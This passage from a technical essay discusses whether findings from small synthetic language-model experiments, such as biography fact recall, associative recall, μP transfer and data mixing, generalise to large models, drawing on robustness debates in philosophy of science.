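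Researchers can learn more from an ablation like this, which removes the effect, than from one that leaves it intact. They have found a condition that matters and can check whether it holds in the case they care about, whereas an ablation that leaves the effect intact rules out only one of the many conditions that might matter. For example, the importance of shuffling suggests that a large model will have more trouble recalling facts that always appear in the same order, as in a database entry copied from site to site, than facts that appear in varied passages. Researchers could test this on ordinary pretraining text. The finding that weight decay makes little difference leads to no comparable prediction.

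When an ablation removes the effect, it also shows that the measurement can detect a difference. If the curves look alike after every ablation, the comparison may be too coarse to detect one.

It can also provide clues about the mechanism. Allen-Zhu and Li had found with probes that a model can take a shortcut by relying on the preceding sentences instead of the name, and shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut.

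The finding that varied biographies are crucial is limited to this set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li had shown that a model can learn to recall facts about people with a single fixed biography if enough other people have varied ones, so not every person needs varied biographies. Other features of the data remain untested. For instance, Zucchet and colleagues believe that pronouns could replace most of the repeated names without much effect, but they didn't try it.

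### When two curves count as similar

"Qualitatively similar" is a judgement by eye. Researchers who study the robustness of statistical findings have more exact vocabulary. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) assesses ten papers by trying other defensible ways of analysing the evidence, and distinguishes five ways in which a conclusion can fail:

- The effect usually has the opposite sign.
- The effect has the same sign but is much smaller.
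- The effect is no longer statistically significant.
- A diagnostic test attributes the estimate to something other than the supposed cause.
- Different reasonable versions of the analysis answer different questions.

All five have counterparts in learning curves. A plateau can vanish under another setting, or persist but become much shorter. The difference between two plateaus can be smaller than the difference between two seeds. A flat stretch can come from something other than the missing recall route, such as a learning rate too low for progress. The same measure can also mean different things in different data. In natural text, for example, names carry clues, so the loss on facts would mean something different there than in synthetic data. One of the ten papers passed on sign, size and significance but failed the diagnostic test, so passing the first three does not guarantee passing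 the fourth.

To make the claim about plateaus measurable, one could define a plateau as starting when the attribute loss first comes within 2% of the no-knowledge baseline and ending when it first falls more than 2% below it. With a baseline of 6.78, 2% is about 0.14. For each setting, one would divide the length of the plateau by its length in the default run, then report the median and spread of these ratios. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports effect sizes in this way. Precision is limited by the spacing of the checkpoints, which in a default run are 125 steps apart for the first 2,000 steps and about 500 steps apart after that. This is fine for a plateau of several thousand steps but too coarse for the shortest ones.

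Sign stability is a simple measure for claims about the direction of an effect. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) defines it as the share of estimates with the same sign as the average estimate, and notes that an earlier definition left open which sign to compare with. That choice can change the result greatly. If an intervention shortens the plateau by 100 steps in nine settings and lengthens it by 2,000 in a tenth, it lengthens the plateau by 110 steps on average. Sign stability is then 10%, but it would be 90% if estimates were compared with the majority's sign.

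Either percentage also depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding twenty learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.0008 would probably give results that agree with one another, raising the percentage without testing anything new.

### What agreement between models can prove

Philosophers of science have long debated how much it proves when different models agree. The debate began in population biology. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) points out that modellers in that field have no comprehensive theory of how much each simplification distorts their results. Researchers who study learning dynamics have much the same problem.

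In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result they agree on a "robust theorem" and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broad range of conditions. This followed from a model with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of environments, and one with explicit genetics.

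He contrasted this with a result that is not robust. In the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

x is the size of the population, r is its intrinsic growth rate and K is the size that the environment can support. One can derive from this equation that a higher r leads to a smaller average population, because r also speeds up the crash whenever x exceeds K. But if predators remove a fraction p of the population, which adds the term −px, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), and a higher r now makes it larger.

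The argument from robustness has these steps:

1. Several models all imply a result R.
2. The models share a core assumption C and differ in their simplifications.
3. If R came from one of the simplifications, the models without it would probably not imply R.
4. So R follows from C and not from the simplifications.
5. C is true of the real system.
6. So R is true of the real system.

William Wimsatt extended the idea to science in general in 1981, describing robustness as a way to distinguish the reliable from the unreliable. According to *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022), his account requires that a result stay the same across independent processes or models, and that researchers find the limits of this invariance. For the biography experiments, that would mean searching for the settings at which the three phases disappear.

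Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the argument in 1993. In Weisberg's summary, they distinguish between cases where the modeller knows that at least one model is true, knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know either way. Agreement guarantees R only if at least one model is true. But modellers turn to robustness because all their models are simplified, and therefore false. False models can agree on a false result. Orzack and Sober also objected that comparing models involves no data, so it cannot replace evidence.

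The objection is most damaging when it concerns assumptions that all the models share. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) explains that if every line of evidence depends on the same background assumption, the results may agree because that assumption is false. Levins had already described a case in which two quite different models, one of them with many species of predators and prey, both linked a high growth rate (r) to a small population. But in both models r controlled the population's crash as well as its growth, which nobody had intended when defining r.

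All the biography runs rest on the assumption that a model learns facts in isolation. If the plateau is flat because the model has nothing else to learn from, it will be flat at every learning rate and size, and all the runs will be equally misleading about ordinary text. Under the formal standard in *Robustness of Causal Claims* (Pearl, 2012), a conclusion is robust to an assumption if it can be derived without that assumption. By analogy, the plateau is robust to the choice between attention and recurrence because it appears with either, but it has not been shown to be robust to the use of synthetic text, since every run used synthetic text.

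#### Replies to the objection

Levins replied in 1993 that he had never meant robustness to replace observation, which is used both to choose the core assumption and later to test the predictions.

Weisberg replies by claiming only that, other things being equal, the result will follow if a particular structure is present. In his account, researchers first look for a result that a varied group of models share, then identify the common structure that produces it. They then interpret that structure in empirical terms and test what would break the connection between the structure and the result.

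His main example is the effect of a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of average predators to average prey is

ρ = rb/m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so ρ falls and the prey gain ground. If the model also limits the prey to a maximum number K, its regular oscillations disappear, but the ratio becomes

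ρ = r(b/m − 1/(aK))

where a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and the pesticide still lowers it. Whether a real population has the structure that these models share is a separate question, which usually requires observation. Weisberg thus accepts that agreement can show that R follows from C, but not that C is true of a given system.

A similar conditional for the biographies might be that a model's loss on facts will have a plateau if the model needs a route from names to stored facts and nothing else in its training builds that route. The sweeps lend this some support. The second condition is doubtful for ordinary text, where something else in the training may build the route.

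Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* describes Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account as a theory of explanatory discrimination, in which a new variation is useful to the extent that it separates the favoured hypothesis from a rival explanation of the results so far. A sweep over learning rates is the right test if the rival explanation is that the plateau comes from an odd learning rate. If the rival is that the plateau comes from isolated data, only changing the data can test it. For experimenters, this is probably the most useful reply to the worry about shared assumptions, because they can use it to choose what to vary next.

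Lehtinen accepts much of this but thinks Schupbach's formal version assumes too much certainty about the next result. In Lehtinen's account, confidence that C is responsible for R should rise when modellers obtain R without an assumption that might have been needed. It should barely rise if everyone already expected that assumption to be irrelevant. By this standard, replacing attention with recurrence was a valuable test, much more so than raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3.

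Orzack and Sober returned to the debate in 2025, with McLoone. Lehtinen reports their argument that a derivation is a logical truth, which a perfect reasoner would already know, so learning of one more derivation cannot count as evidence. Lehtinen answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. Training runs largely avoid this problem, because nobody can work out the result in advance and each run is an observation of a real, small network.

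Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness can confirm anything, and Harris lists prominent names on both sides. Houkes and Vaesen distinguish three types of robustness, one of which concerns parameter values, and argue that results of different types cannot be combined into a single robust theorem. If they are right, researchers listing ablations should not count a sweep over learning rates and a change of architecture as two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

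### Failures that come from tuning

The argument from robustness depends on the assumption that each variant was tested fairly. Research on a different synthetic task, which tests recall from context, shows that this assumption can easily be false.

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) begins by comparing 17 language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which combine nearby and distant tokens through filters that stay the same for every input. The gated-convolution models had perplexities up to 2.1 points higher than the attention models (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

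Only 6.4% of tokens accounted for 82% of the average gap. Each of these tokens completed a pair that had appeared earlier in the same passage but was not very common in the training data. For example, if a text mentions "Tim Rice" and later says "Tim" again, a model can predict "Rice" by looking back. An attention model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.16 on these tokens, against 5.00 for a slightly larger model called Hyena. On all other tokens, Hyena was marginally better, at 12.28 against 12.45.

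This was surprising because gated convolutions had scored perfectly on earlier synthetic tests of recall. Those tests required one recall per input, always at the same position, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying positions from a large vocabulary. The earlier tests showed no difference between architectures because they left out these features, which make recall difficult.

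Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore defined multi-query associative recall. The input is a sequence of tokens x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁. If the token at position i also occurred at an earlier position j, the model must output the token that followed it there, xⱼ₊₁. For example, after the pairs A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1 and E 2, the queries A, C, F, E and B require the answers 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The pairs change with every input, so storing them in the weights would not help.

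On this task, two-layer attention models with a width of 64 succeeded at every sequence length, while the gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the sequence length. The team concluded that gated convolutions are inefficient at recall because their filters don't adapt to the input. A test on real text supported this. Adding attention to three layers of a convolutional model with about 360 million parameters, only at tokens that had occurred before, closed 85% of the gap on the recall tokens. Adding it at random positions didn't help.

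The synthetic comparison, however, used only four learning rates per architecture, between 0.0001 and 0.01. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) repeated it with a finer grid in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, a study of more than 3,000 runs. Attention worked across a wide range of learning rates. Hyena and the recurrent model Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates but nearly perfectly in a narrow range that the original grid could miss. With a suitable learning rate, Mamba solved the task even when the sequence was much longer than the model was wide.

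A coarse grid of learning rates can lead researchers to blame an architecture for a failure caused by the learning rate. Four learning rates spread evenly over a factor of 100 on a logarithmic scale are a factor of 4.6 apart. Suppose a model trains well only within a window whose upper end is twice its lower end. If that window is equally likely to start anywhere between two neighboring grid points, the grid misses it about 55% of the time.

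Here the effect of changing the architecture depends on the learning rate, and experiments that vary one factor at a time cannot detect such an interaction. It resembles the case in which a slight change of learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets. Because results depend on the settings, repeated failures prove only that a model didn't learn at the settings tried, whereas one successful run proves that it can learn the task. Hawk's success on the biographies is therefore stronger evidence than a failure would have been, although Zucchet and colleagues had reduced the risk of a misleading failure by trying five learning rates that were only a factor of two apart.

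Okpekpe and Orvieto found that "model size" can mislead in a similar way. On a second task, copying a whole string, they compared models with these results:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

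Matching parameter counts by adding layers would suggest that Mamba can barely copy, while matching them by adding width would suggest that it copies as well as a Transformer. With a single layer, the advantage on multi-query recall reversed, as Mamba solved the task and attention failed at every width.

Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how easily they train, rather than in what they can represent. The evidence for this is good for Mamba on these tasks, but weaker as a general claim. Hyena still did much worse than attention at small widths after careful tuning, and a network that compresses the past into a fixed-size summary can store only a limited amount of information. The most striking reversal doesn't contradict the main comparison in *Zoology*, because that paper did not include Mamba, which appeared only in a related blog post. Okpekpe and Orvieto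 also did not retrain the language models from *Zoology*, so their results weaken one explanation of the gap on real text but don't show that better tuning would close it.

Ablations can give conflicting results even with extensive tuning. Okpekpe and Orvieto removed the short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, from a one-layer Mamba, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) removed the same component from two-layer Mamba models, which then did not learn associative recall at all. Both studies tried a wide range of learning rates.

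Arora, Rathi and colleagues used a different set-up, with one question per input, 16 passes through the data instead of 50, and narrower models. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain the conflict, and neither study varied them all. On a second task, in which related tokens need not be next to each other, Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that Mamba didn't need the short convolution, reaching 93.4% without it at a width of 256.

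They also examined the networks' internal mechanisms by corrupting part of the input and then restoring the original activations at one position at a time. With its short convolution, Mamba linked and retrieved a pair within a single layer. Without the convolution, on the second task, it used two layers, much as attention does. It kept most of its accuracy by learning a different mechanism, which comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed.

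## Theory: when a result in a simplified model should carry over

A theory can help researchers judge whether a result will hold in settings that ablations haven't tested. It may explain why some difference between the small model and the large one shouldn't matter, or identify the quantity that controls the effect, so that researchers know what to measure in the large model.

### The case from physics

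Liu defends toy models by pointing to their success in physics. A magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature, called the Curie temperature. The Ising model reduces the magnet to a grid of atoms, each pointing up (s = 1) or down (s = −1), with energy

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

The sum runs over pairs of neighbours, and J is the strength of their interaction. Neighbours that point the same way lower the energy, while heat disturbs the alignment. Liu notes that these two effects are enough to produce the transition, and even to predict the Curie temperature of some materials.

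Physicists also have a theoretical reason, called universality, to trust the Ising model. Just below the Curie temperature T_c, the magnetization is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. In three dimensions, β is about 0.33 for the Ising model, for a class of real magnets, and for the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour. These values match because most microscopic details stop mattering near the transition, and β depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system. The Curie temperature does depend on the details, and a model that is simplified too far may have no transition at all. Ernst Ising solved the model for a one-dimensional chain, found no transition above absolute zero, and wrongly concluded that there would be none in three dimensions either.

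Research on language models has few results of this kind. Nobody has shown, for example, that the length of a plateau depends on only two or three features of the network and the data. Someone who simplifies a model therefore can't tell in advance whether the change is harmless, like using a different grid, or invalidates the result, like removing a dimension. Liu also warns against copying toy models wholesale from physics, because physicists have to explain data fixed by nature, whereas AI researchers can design their own.

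### Factual recall as an associative memory

The theory closest to the biography experiments comes from Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They begin with a simple way to store pairs of tokens in a matrix. Each input token x has a vector eₓ of d numbers, and each output token y has a vector u_y. The matrix is a sum over all N pairs:

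W = Σ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

where f(x) is the token paired with x. To look up x, one multiplies W by eₓ and picks the output vector that matches the result best. The right answer scores about 1, and the other pairs add interference, because random vectors overlap slightly. Two random vectors of length 1 have an overlap of around 1/√d, so each pair contributes about 1/d with a random sign, and all of them together contribute about √N/d. With d = 512 and 2,500 pairs, the interference is about 0.1, which is small enough for the right answer to win. It reaches 1 when N = d², which is also the number of entries in W. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors that arise because the right answer has to beat many wrong ones.

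In Nichani and colleagues' factual-recall task, each input contains a subject such as "France", a relation such as "capital", and random filler tokens, and the model has to produce the answer at the end. They prove that a one-layer Transformer can do this perfectly if the parameters of either its attention layer or its feed-forward layer grow in proportion to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. When they trained models of many shapes, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total number of parameters. These results help explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found a roughly constant number of bits per parameter, but because of the logarithmic factors, the proof doesn't determine that constant.

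To study learning over time, Nichani and colleagues simplify the network further, so that the score of an answer a is a sum over the tokens z in the input:

score(a) = Σ k(z) v(a, z)

Here k(z) is the attention to token z, and v(a, z) is the support that z gives to answer a. During training, k and v each grow at a rate that depends on the other. Both start near zero, so learning about a token begins slowly and then speeds up. Learning is also faster for tokens that appear more often. With S equally common subjects and R equally common relations, each relation appears S/R times as often as each subject. The default biography run has 64,000 people and six types of fact, so this ratio is more than 10,000.

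They prove that when subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model first learns to predict from the relation alone. In one run with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started at ln 32 (3.47), plateaued near ln 8 (2.08), and then fell to zero. During the plateau, a model given "capital" and "France" would name the capital of a random country. The plateau is at the no-knowledge baseline, as in the biography experiments.

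The proof requires S ≥ 8R√(2M), where M is the largest number of answers for any relation. In this example that means at least 128 subjects, so the run with 16 shows that the plateau also occurs well outside the proven range. With six relations and up to 800 answers each, the condition requires about 1,900 subjects, and every biography population is larger than that. But for those numbers the proof also requires a filler vocabulary almost a thousand times larger than the length of the input, whereas biographies constantly repeat the same template words. The theorem accounts for the order of learning and the height of the plateau, but not for the finding that the plateau's length is nearly proportional to the population.

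The proof of stepwise learning rests on many simplifications:

| | In the proof | In a typical large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | one attention layer, no feed-forward layer | dozens of both |
| Attention | raw scores (linear attention) | softmax, which makes the weights positive with a sum of 1 |
| Token vectors | fixed and perpendicular, with as many dimensions as tokens | learned and overlapping, with far fewer dimensions |
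| Starting parameters | small and the same for every token | random |
| Optimizer | infinitely small steps on the exact average loss | finite, noisy steps, often with AdamW |
| Training signal | the answer only | every token |
| Facts | equally common, with one-token answers that no two relations share | uneven, with longer answers that relations often share |
| Other words | random filler | informative text |

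Nichani and colleagues reversed two of these simplifications by training a softmax attention layer with random, overlapping vectors, and they saw a similar plateau. The assumption about shared answers is more serious. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and lives in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and lives in Paris. The sums for Ann and "birthplace" and for Ben and "residence" must both favour Paris, while the sums for Ann and "residence" and for Ben and "birthplace" must both favour Rome. But the two Paris sums together contain the same four contributions as the two Rome sums, so one total can't favour Paris while the other favours Rome. The simplified network therefore can't learn all four facts, however long it trains.

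The capacity results require overlapping vectors, but the proof of stepwise learning requires perpendicular ones, so neither covers a model that is close to its capacity and still learning in stages.

Nichani and colleagues also simplify by keeping the token vectors fixed, which forces the model to store facts in its attention or feed-forward layers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn the vectors and allow relations to share answers. They prove that each subject's vector can then store all the answers about that subject, while a small feed-forward layer selects the one that answers the question. The necessary width grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from a thousand subjects to a million roughly doubles it.

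Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained feed-forward layer and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, and the network answered questions about new facts without further training. The total number of parameters is similar in both theories, so the number of facts is still proportional to the number of parameters, but the facts are stored in a different place. This matters for explanations of forgetting that rely on overwriting in the feed-forward layers. However, real names usually consist of several tokens, and Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in large models such structured vectors may form in intermediate layers instead.

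### Why template words come first

Wang and colleagues, who observed the plateau in Pythia-160M, explain it with a similar theory. Their one-layer network also adds up contributions from separate tokens. They assume linear attention, one-token answers, plain stochastic gradient descent, and a fixed query word such as "was" before every answer. They also assume that stored associations change much faster than attention, which lets them treat attention as constant while the network learns facts.

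Under these assumptions, the error in what the network has stored about a token shrinks each time the token appears. Leaving out noise, and replacing their matrices with single numbers, the remaining share of the error after n appearances is about

(1 − ηah)ⁿ

where η is the learning rate, a is the attention to the token, and h depends on how the network's probability is spread over the possible answers. If ηah is 0.01, five appearances leave 95% of the error and 500 leave less than 1%.

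The main dataset has five biographies for each of 100,000 people and 100 templates for each type of fact. In one pass, a given template appears about 5,000 times, but a given person's university appears only five times. The model therefore learns what the templates imply long before what the names imply. A correct answer requires both, so the necessary token that the model learns most slowly limits accuracy, even while the model makes progress on others.

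The formula is also compatible with the patching experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, which removed the plateau without making any name more common. Attention to a name multiplies the speed of learning, so better attention has the same effect as seeing the name more often. But because the theory treats attention as fixed, it can't predict how long good attention takes to develop.

The checkpoints that Wang and colleagues compared fit this theory, since answers during the plateau depended mostly on the template. But the comparison is weak evidence for their explanation, because any account in which the model learns the type of fact first would predict the same result. A stronger test would change how often each template appears while keeping the people the same. Pythia is a standard multi-layer Transformer, so the comparison does test the theory outside its simplified network, but the training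 data was still simplified, consisting of the same kind of invented biographies.

The theory also led to a riskier prediction, about forgetting. A common remedy penalizes changes to parameters that matter for old knowledge. According to the theory, this slows forgetting but doesn't change the solution training eventually reaches. In Pythia-160M, accuracy on the first token of answers about the original people was 9.1% without the penalty and between 8.7% and 9.1% with it, at three strengths. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, the penalty lowered accuracy from 25% to between 13% and 23%. The theory correctly predicted that the penalty wouldn't preserve the old facts, but it gave no reason to expect the penalty to lower accuracy further in one of the two models.

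Names are a problem for this theory for the same reason that shared answers are a problem for Nichani and colleagues' analysis. If a first name and a surname make separate contributions, the network can't learn arbitrary facts about people who share one or the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty in extending their analysis to deeper models is explaining how several tokens combine into one concept.

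### Carrying a learning rate from narrow to wide networks

In one case, researchers can use theory to transfer a result from a small model to a large one. With maximal-update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, they can transfer the best learning rate.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up as many inputs as the previous layer has units. An optimizer such as Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the unit's output changes in proportion to the learning rate times the width. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore be far too high for a wide one. To keep the effect of each step constant, μP sets the learning rate of the hidden weight matrices to

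η₂ = η₁ × d₁/d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths. Vector-like parameters, such as biases, keep the same learning rate, as *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) explains. The variance of the starting weights in hidden layers is also inversely proportional to the width.

If the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.004, then at a width of 4,096 the hidden matrices should have a learning rate of 0.004/16 = 0.00025, while the biases stay at 0.004. At equal depth, the wide network has about 256 times as many hidden weights, so searching for the learning rate on the narrow one saves most of the compute.

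Under μP, training approaches a well-defined limit as the width goes to infinity, so two sufficiently wide networks should learn in similar ways. This is probably the closest that neural network research has come to universality, with width as the detail that stops mattering. The formal results are still narrow. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first proof that the best learning rate transfers across widths applies to linear networks. For Transformers, the evidence comes from experiments.

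Some of those experiments suggest that the method works for a different reason. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay, rather than μP, keeps the updates similar across widths. They conclude that μP acts mainly as a kind of warm-up, a period of lower learning rates at the beginning. This is a clear example of Liu's objection that a result can carry over from a toy for entirely different reasons.

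The reason a result carries over matters once researchers change something the theory treats as secondary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tested μP with 20 training tokens per parameter, so wider models also trained for longer. With the usual setting for weight decay, the best learning rate under μP fell as width increased. A different rule for weight decay mostly removed this trend, but the loss curves around the best learning rate still changed shape.

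The original rule covers only width, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about depth. In one comparison in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), which kept the optimizer and type of normalization the same, one depth rule transferred the best learning rate between networks of different depths and another failed to.

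Even where μP works, it transfers a setting only between models that train on the same kind of data. It would help researchers repeat the biography experiments fairly in wider models, but the plateau might have a different length there, and it might not appear when models train on natural text.

### What small models never learn

A small model may also fail to learn something that a larger one does learn, however long it trains. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from the standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

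L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to training runs. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but the term that depends on size remains. Under Huang and colleagues' exponents (α = 0.46 and β = 0.51), a model with about four times as many parameters, if it divides its computation optimally between size and data, reaches a loss that the smaller model can't match even with unlimited data. This argument extends the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to, and they note that it may not hold there.

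To find out what the smaller model misses, they trained linear networks on 32 regression tasks at once. Task k makes up a share πₖ of the data and involves several features. Learning its j-th feature reduces the error on that task by λₖⱼ. They prove that the best network with N hidden units keeps the N features with the highest utility:

uₖⱼ = πₖλₖⱼ

For example, suppose that one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and that the features of each have λ = 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the best feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with four units uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network with five units also learns the first feature of the rare task. The four-unit network could have learned that feature if it had trained on the rare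 task alone.

According to the theory, a small network learns a little from each batch of rare examples, but updates from the common tasks overwrite what it learned before the next batch arrives. A wider network has enough units to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which their updates become weak. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for long stretches and then presented many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

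They then tested the theory on ordinary text by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into the text, comparison and modular addition, with arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. Task frequencies ranged from roughly a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks and also solved examples they had not seen in training. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction that mattered for the comparison task, which is a sign of interference, whereas in the 1-billion-parameter model they were almost perpendicular to it.

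The agreement covers a thousandfold range of model sizes, so this theory is much better tested on natural text than the theories of the plateau. Huang and colleagues did not test extreme frequencies or models larger than 4 billion parameters, and they regard their account as one of several complementary explanations of why size helps.

If this is right, a negative result from a small model is weak evidence about a large one when the data contain many competing tasks. A positive result from a small model trained on a single task may also be misleading. The biography models had nothing else to learn, so a model of the same size might never learn the same facts if they were only a small part of ordinary text.

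The theory also suggests that a small experiment may need to include a feature more often than a large model's data mixture does to reproduce what the large model learns. Whether a model learns a feature depends on how the feature's utility compares with that of the least useful feature the model keeps, and this threshold falls as models grow. In the example with two tasks, raising the rare task's share from 5% to 6% is enough for the network with four units to learn that task's first feature. Theories of how models divide their capacity among the datasets in a mixture also include the idea of adjusting frequency for model size.

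The regression theory assumes, however, that different tasks share no features, so common tasks can hinder rare ones but never help them. In the biography experiments, frequently mentioned people helped the model learn about everyone else, because the model used the same mechanism to recall facts about all of them. Whether extra text about common subjects helps or harms a rare fact therefore depends on how much of the recall mechanism they share, which can't be determined from frequency or model size.

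## Synthetic facts mixed into ordinary training text

The models in the biography experiments trained only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on invented biographies mixed with web pages. They varied the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from the biographies.

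### Thresholds in mixing ratio and model size

The biographies followed the design of Allen-Zhu and Li, with five facts per person, five templates per fact and the sentences in random order. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of more than a trillion tokens. The biography dataset was far smaller, so training covered each person many times but never completed one pass through the web pages. To test a fact, Gu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence and counted its completion as correct only if it matched exactly. Random guessing would get 0.44% right.

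A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included synthetic biographies of 320,000 people, learned almost nothing from the biographies when their share of the text (the mixing ratio) was 0.25 or less. Its accuracy, averaged over three seeds, was 0.8% at a ratio of 0.25, 7% at 0.3, 28% at 0.35, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with biographies of 1.28 million people, went from near zero at 0.3 to about 80% at 0.4. At a fixed mixing ratio, there was also a threshold in model size. Accuracy stayed near zero as models got larger and then jumped above 60%, and the jump came at a smaller size when the ratio was higher.

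In runs of equal length, a lower mixing ratio also means fewer encounters with each person. One set of runs separates the two effects, because the 70-million-parameter models in it all saw each biography about 400 times:

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | 39.7% |
| 0.8 | 16 billion | 87.1% |

The last row also shows that a model of this size has room for most of the facts. It could hold nearly ten times as many at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in models trained only on biographies.

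Much longer training didn't help at low ratios. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. The 410-million-parameter model also learned almost nothing at that ratio after about 200 exposures to each person.

At somewhat higher ratios the models did learn, but the time they needed rose steeply as the ratio fell. On the exponential curve that Gu and colleagues fitted to ratios of 0.3 and above, cutting the ratio from 0.4 to 0.3 makes training 3.5 times longer. If only the number of encounters mattered, the same cut would lengthen training by a third. At 0.25, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as the curve predicted. In pure biographies, the plateau ended after roughly the same number of encounters per person whatever the population size, but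 in mixed text the number a model needs depends on what else it is learning.

The thresholds don't seem to result from one unusual training setting or from the strict scoring. The trend was similar at three batch sizes, three learning rates and two learning-rate schedules, and the loss on biographies also changed abruptly. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds when they hid simple reasoning problems in a collection of mathematical web pages. The tasks included calculating the slope of a line through two points and finding the largest of 30 numbers. Both have far more possible problems than the models saw, so the models must have learned a procedure and not just a list of answers.

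The replications with larger models are weaker evidence than their sizes suggest. Gu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on only 2 billion tokens, with biographies of 20,000 people, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, with biographies of 10,000. They kept the populations small so that each person would still appear often enough. They don't say in describing these runs whether they trained from scratch or from existing Pythia checkpoints, though their methods section mentions continued pretraining in connection with the same appendix. Accuracy again changed sharply with the mixing ratio, but these runs used less than one token per parameter, compared with about 460 for the 70-million-parameter model. In such a short run at a low ratio, each person may appear too few times for the plateau to end. The replications therefore show that accuracy also depends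 sharply on the ratio in large models, but they don't show that longer training would be useless.

### Dividing a limited capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by treating a fully trained model as an ideal learner that can store only a limited amount of information and uses it to minimize total loss. As in the knapsack problem, the learner stores whatever lowers the loss most per bit. All the facts in the biographies are equally common, so each bit spent on them lowers the loss by the same amount. Each further bit spent on web text lowers the loss by less, because the learner stores the most useful regularities first.

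Let M be the model's capacity, m the part it spends on biographies, and H the amount it would need to store all the facts. Up to a constant, the loss is

L(m) = r p (H − m) + (1 − r) A (M − m)^(−α)

Here r is the mixing ratio, p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies, and A and α describe how the loss on web text falls as the model devotes more capacity to it. A unit of capacity spent on facts always saves rp. If the whole model is devoted to web text, its last unit saves about (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1). The model should therefore store facts only if

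r p > (1 − r) α A / M^(α+1)

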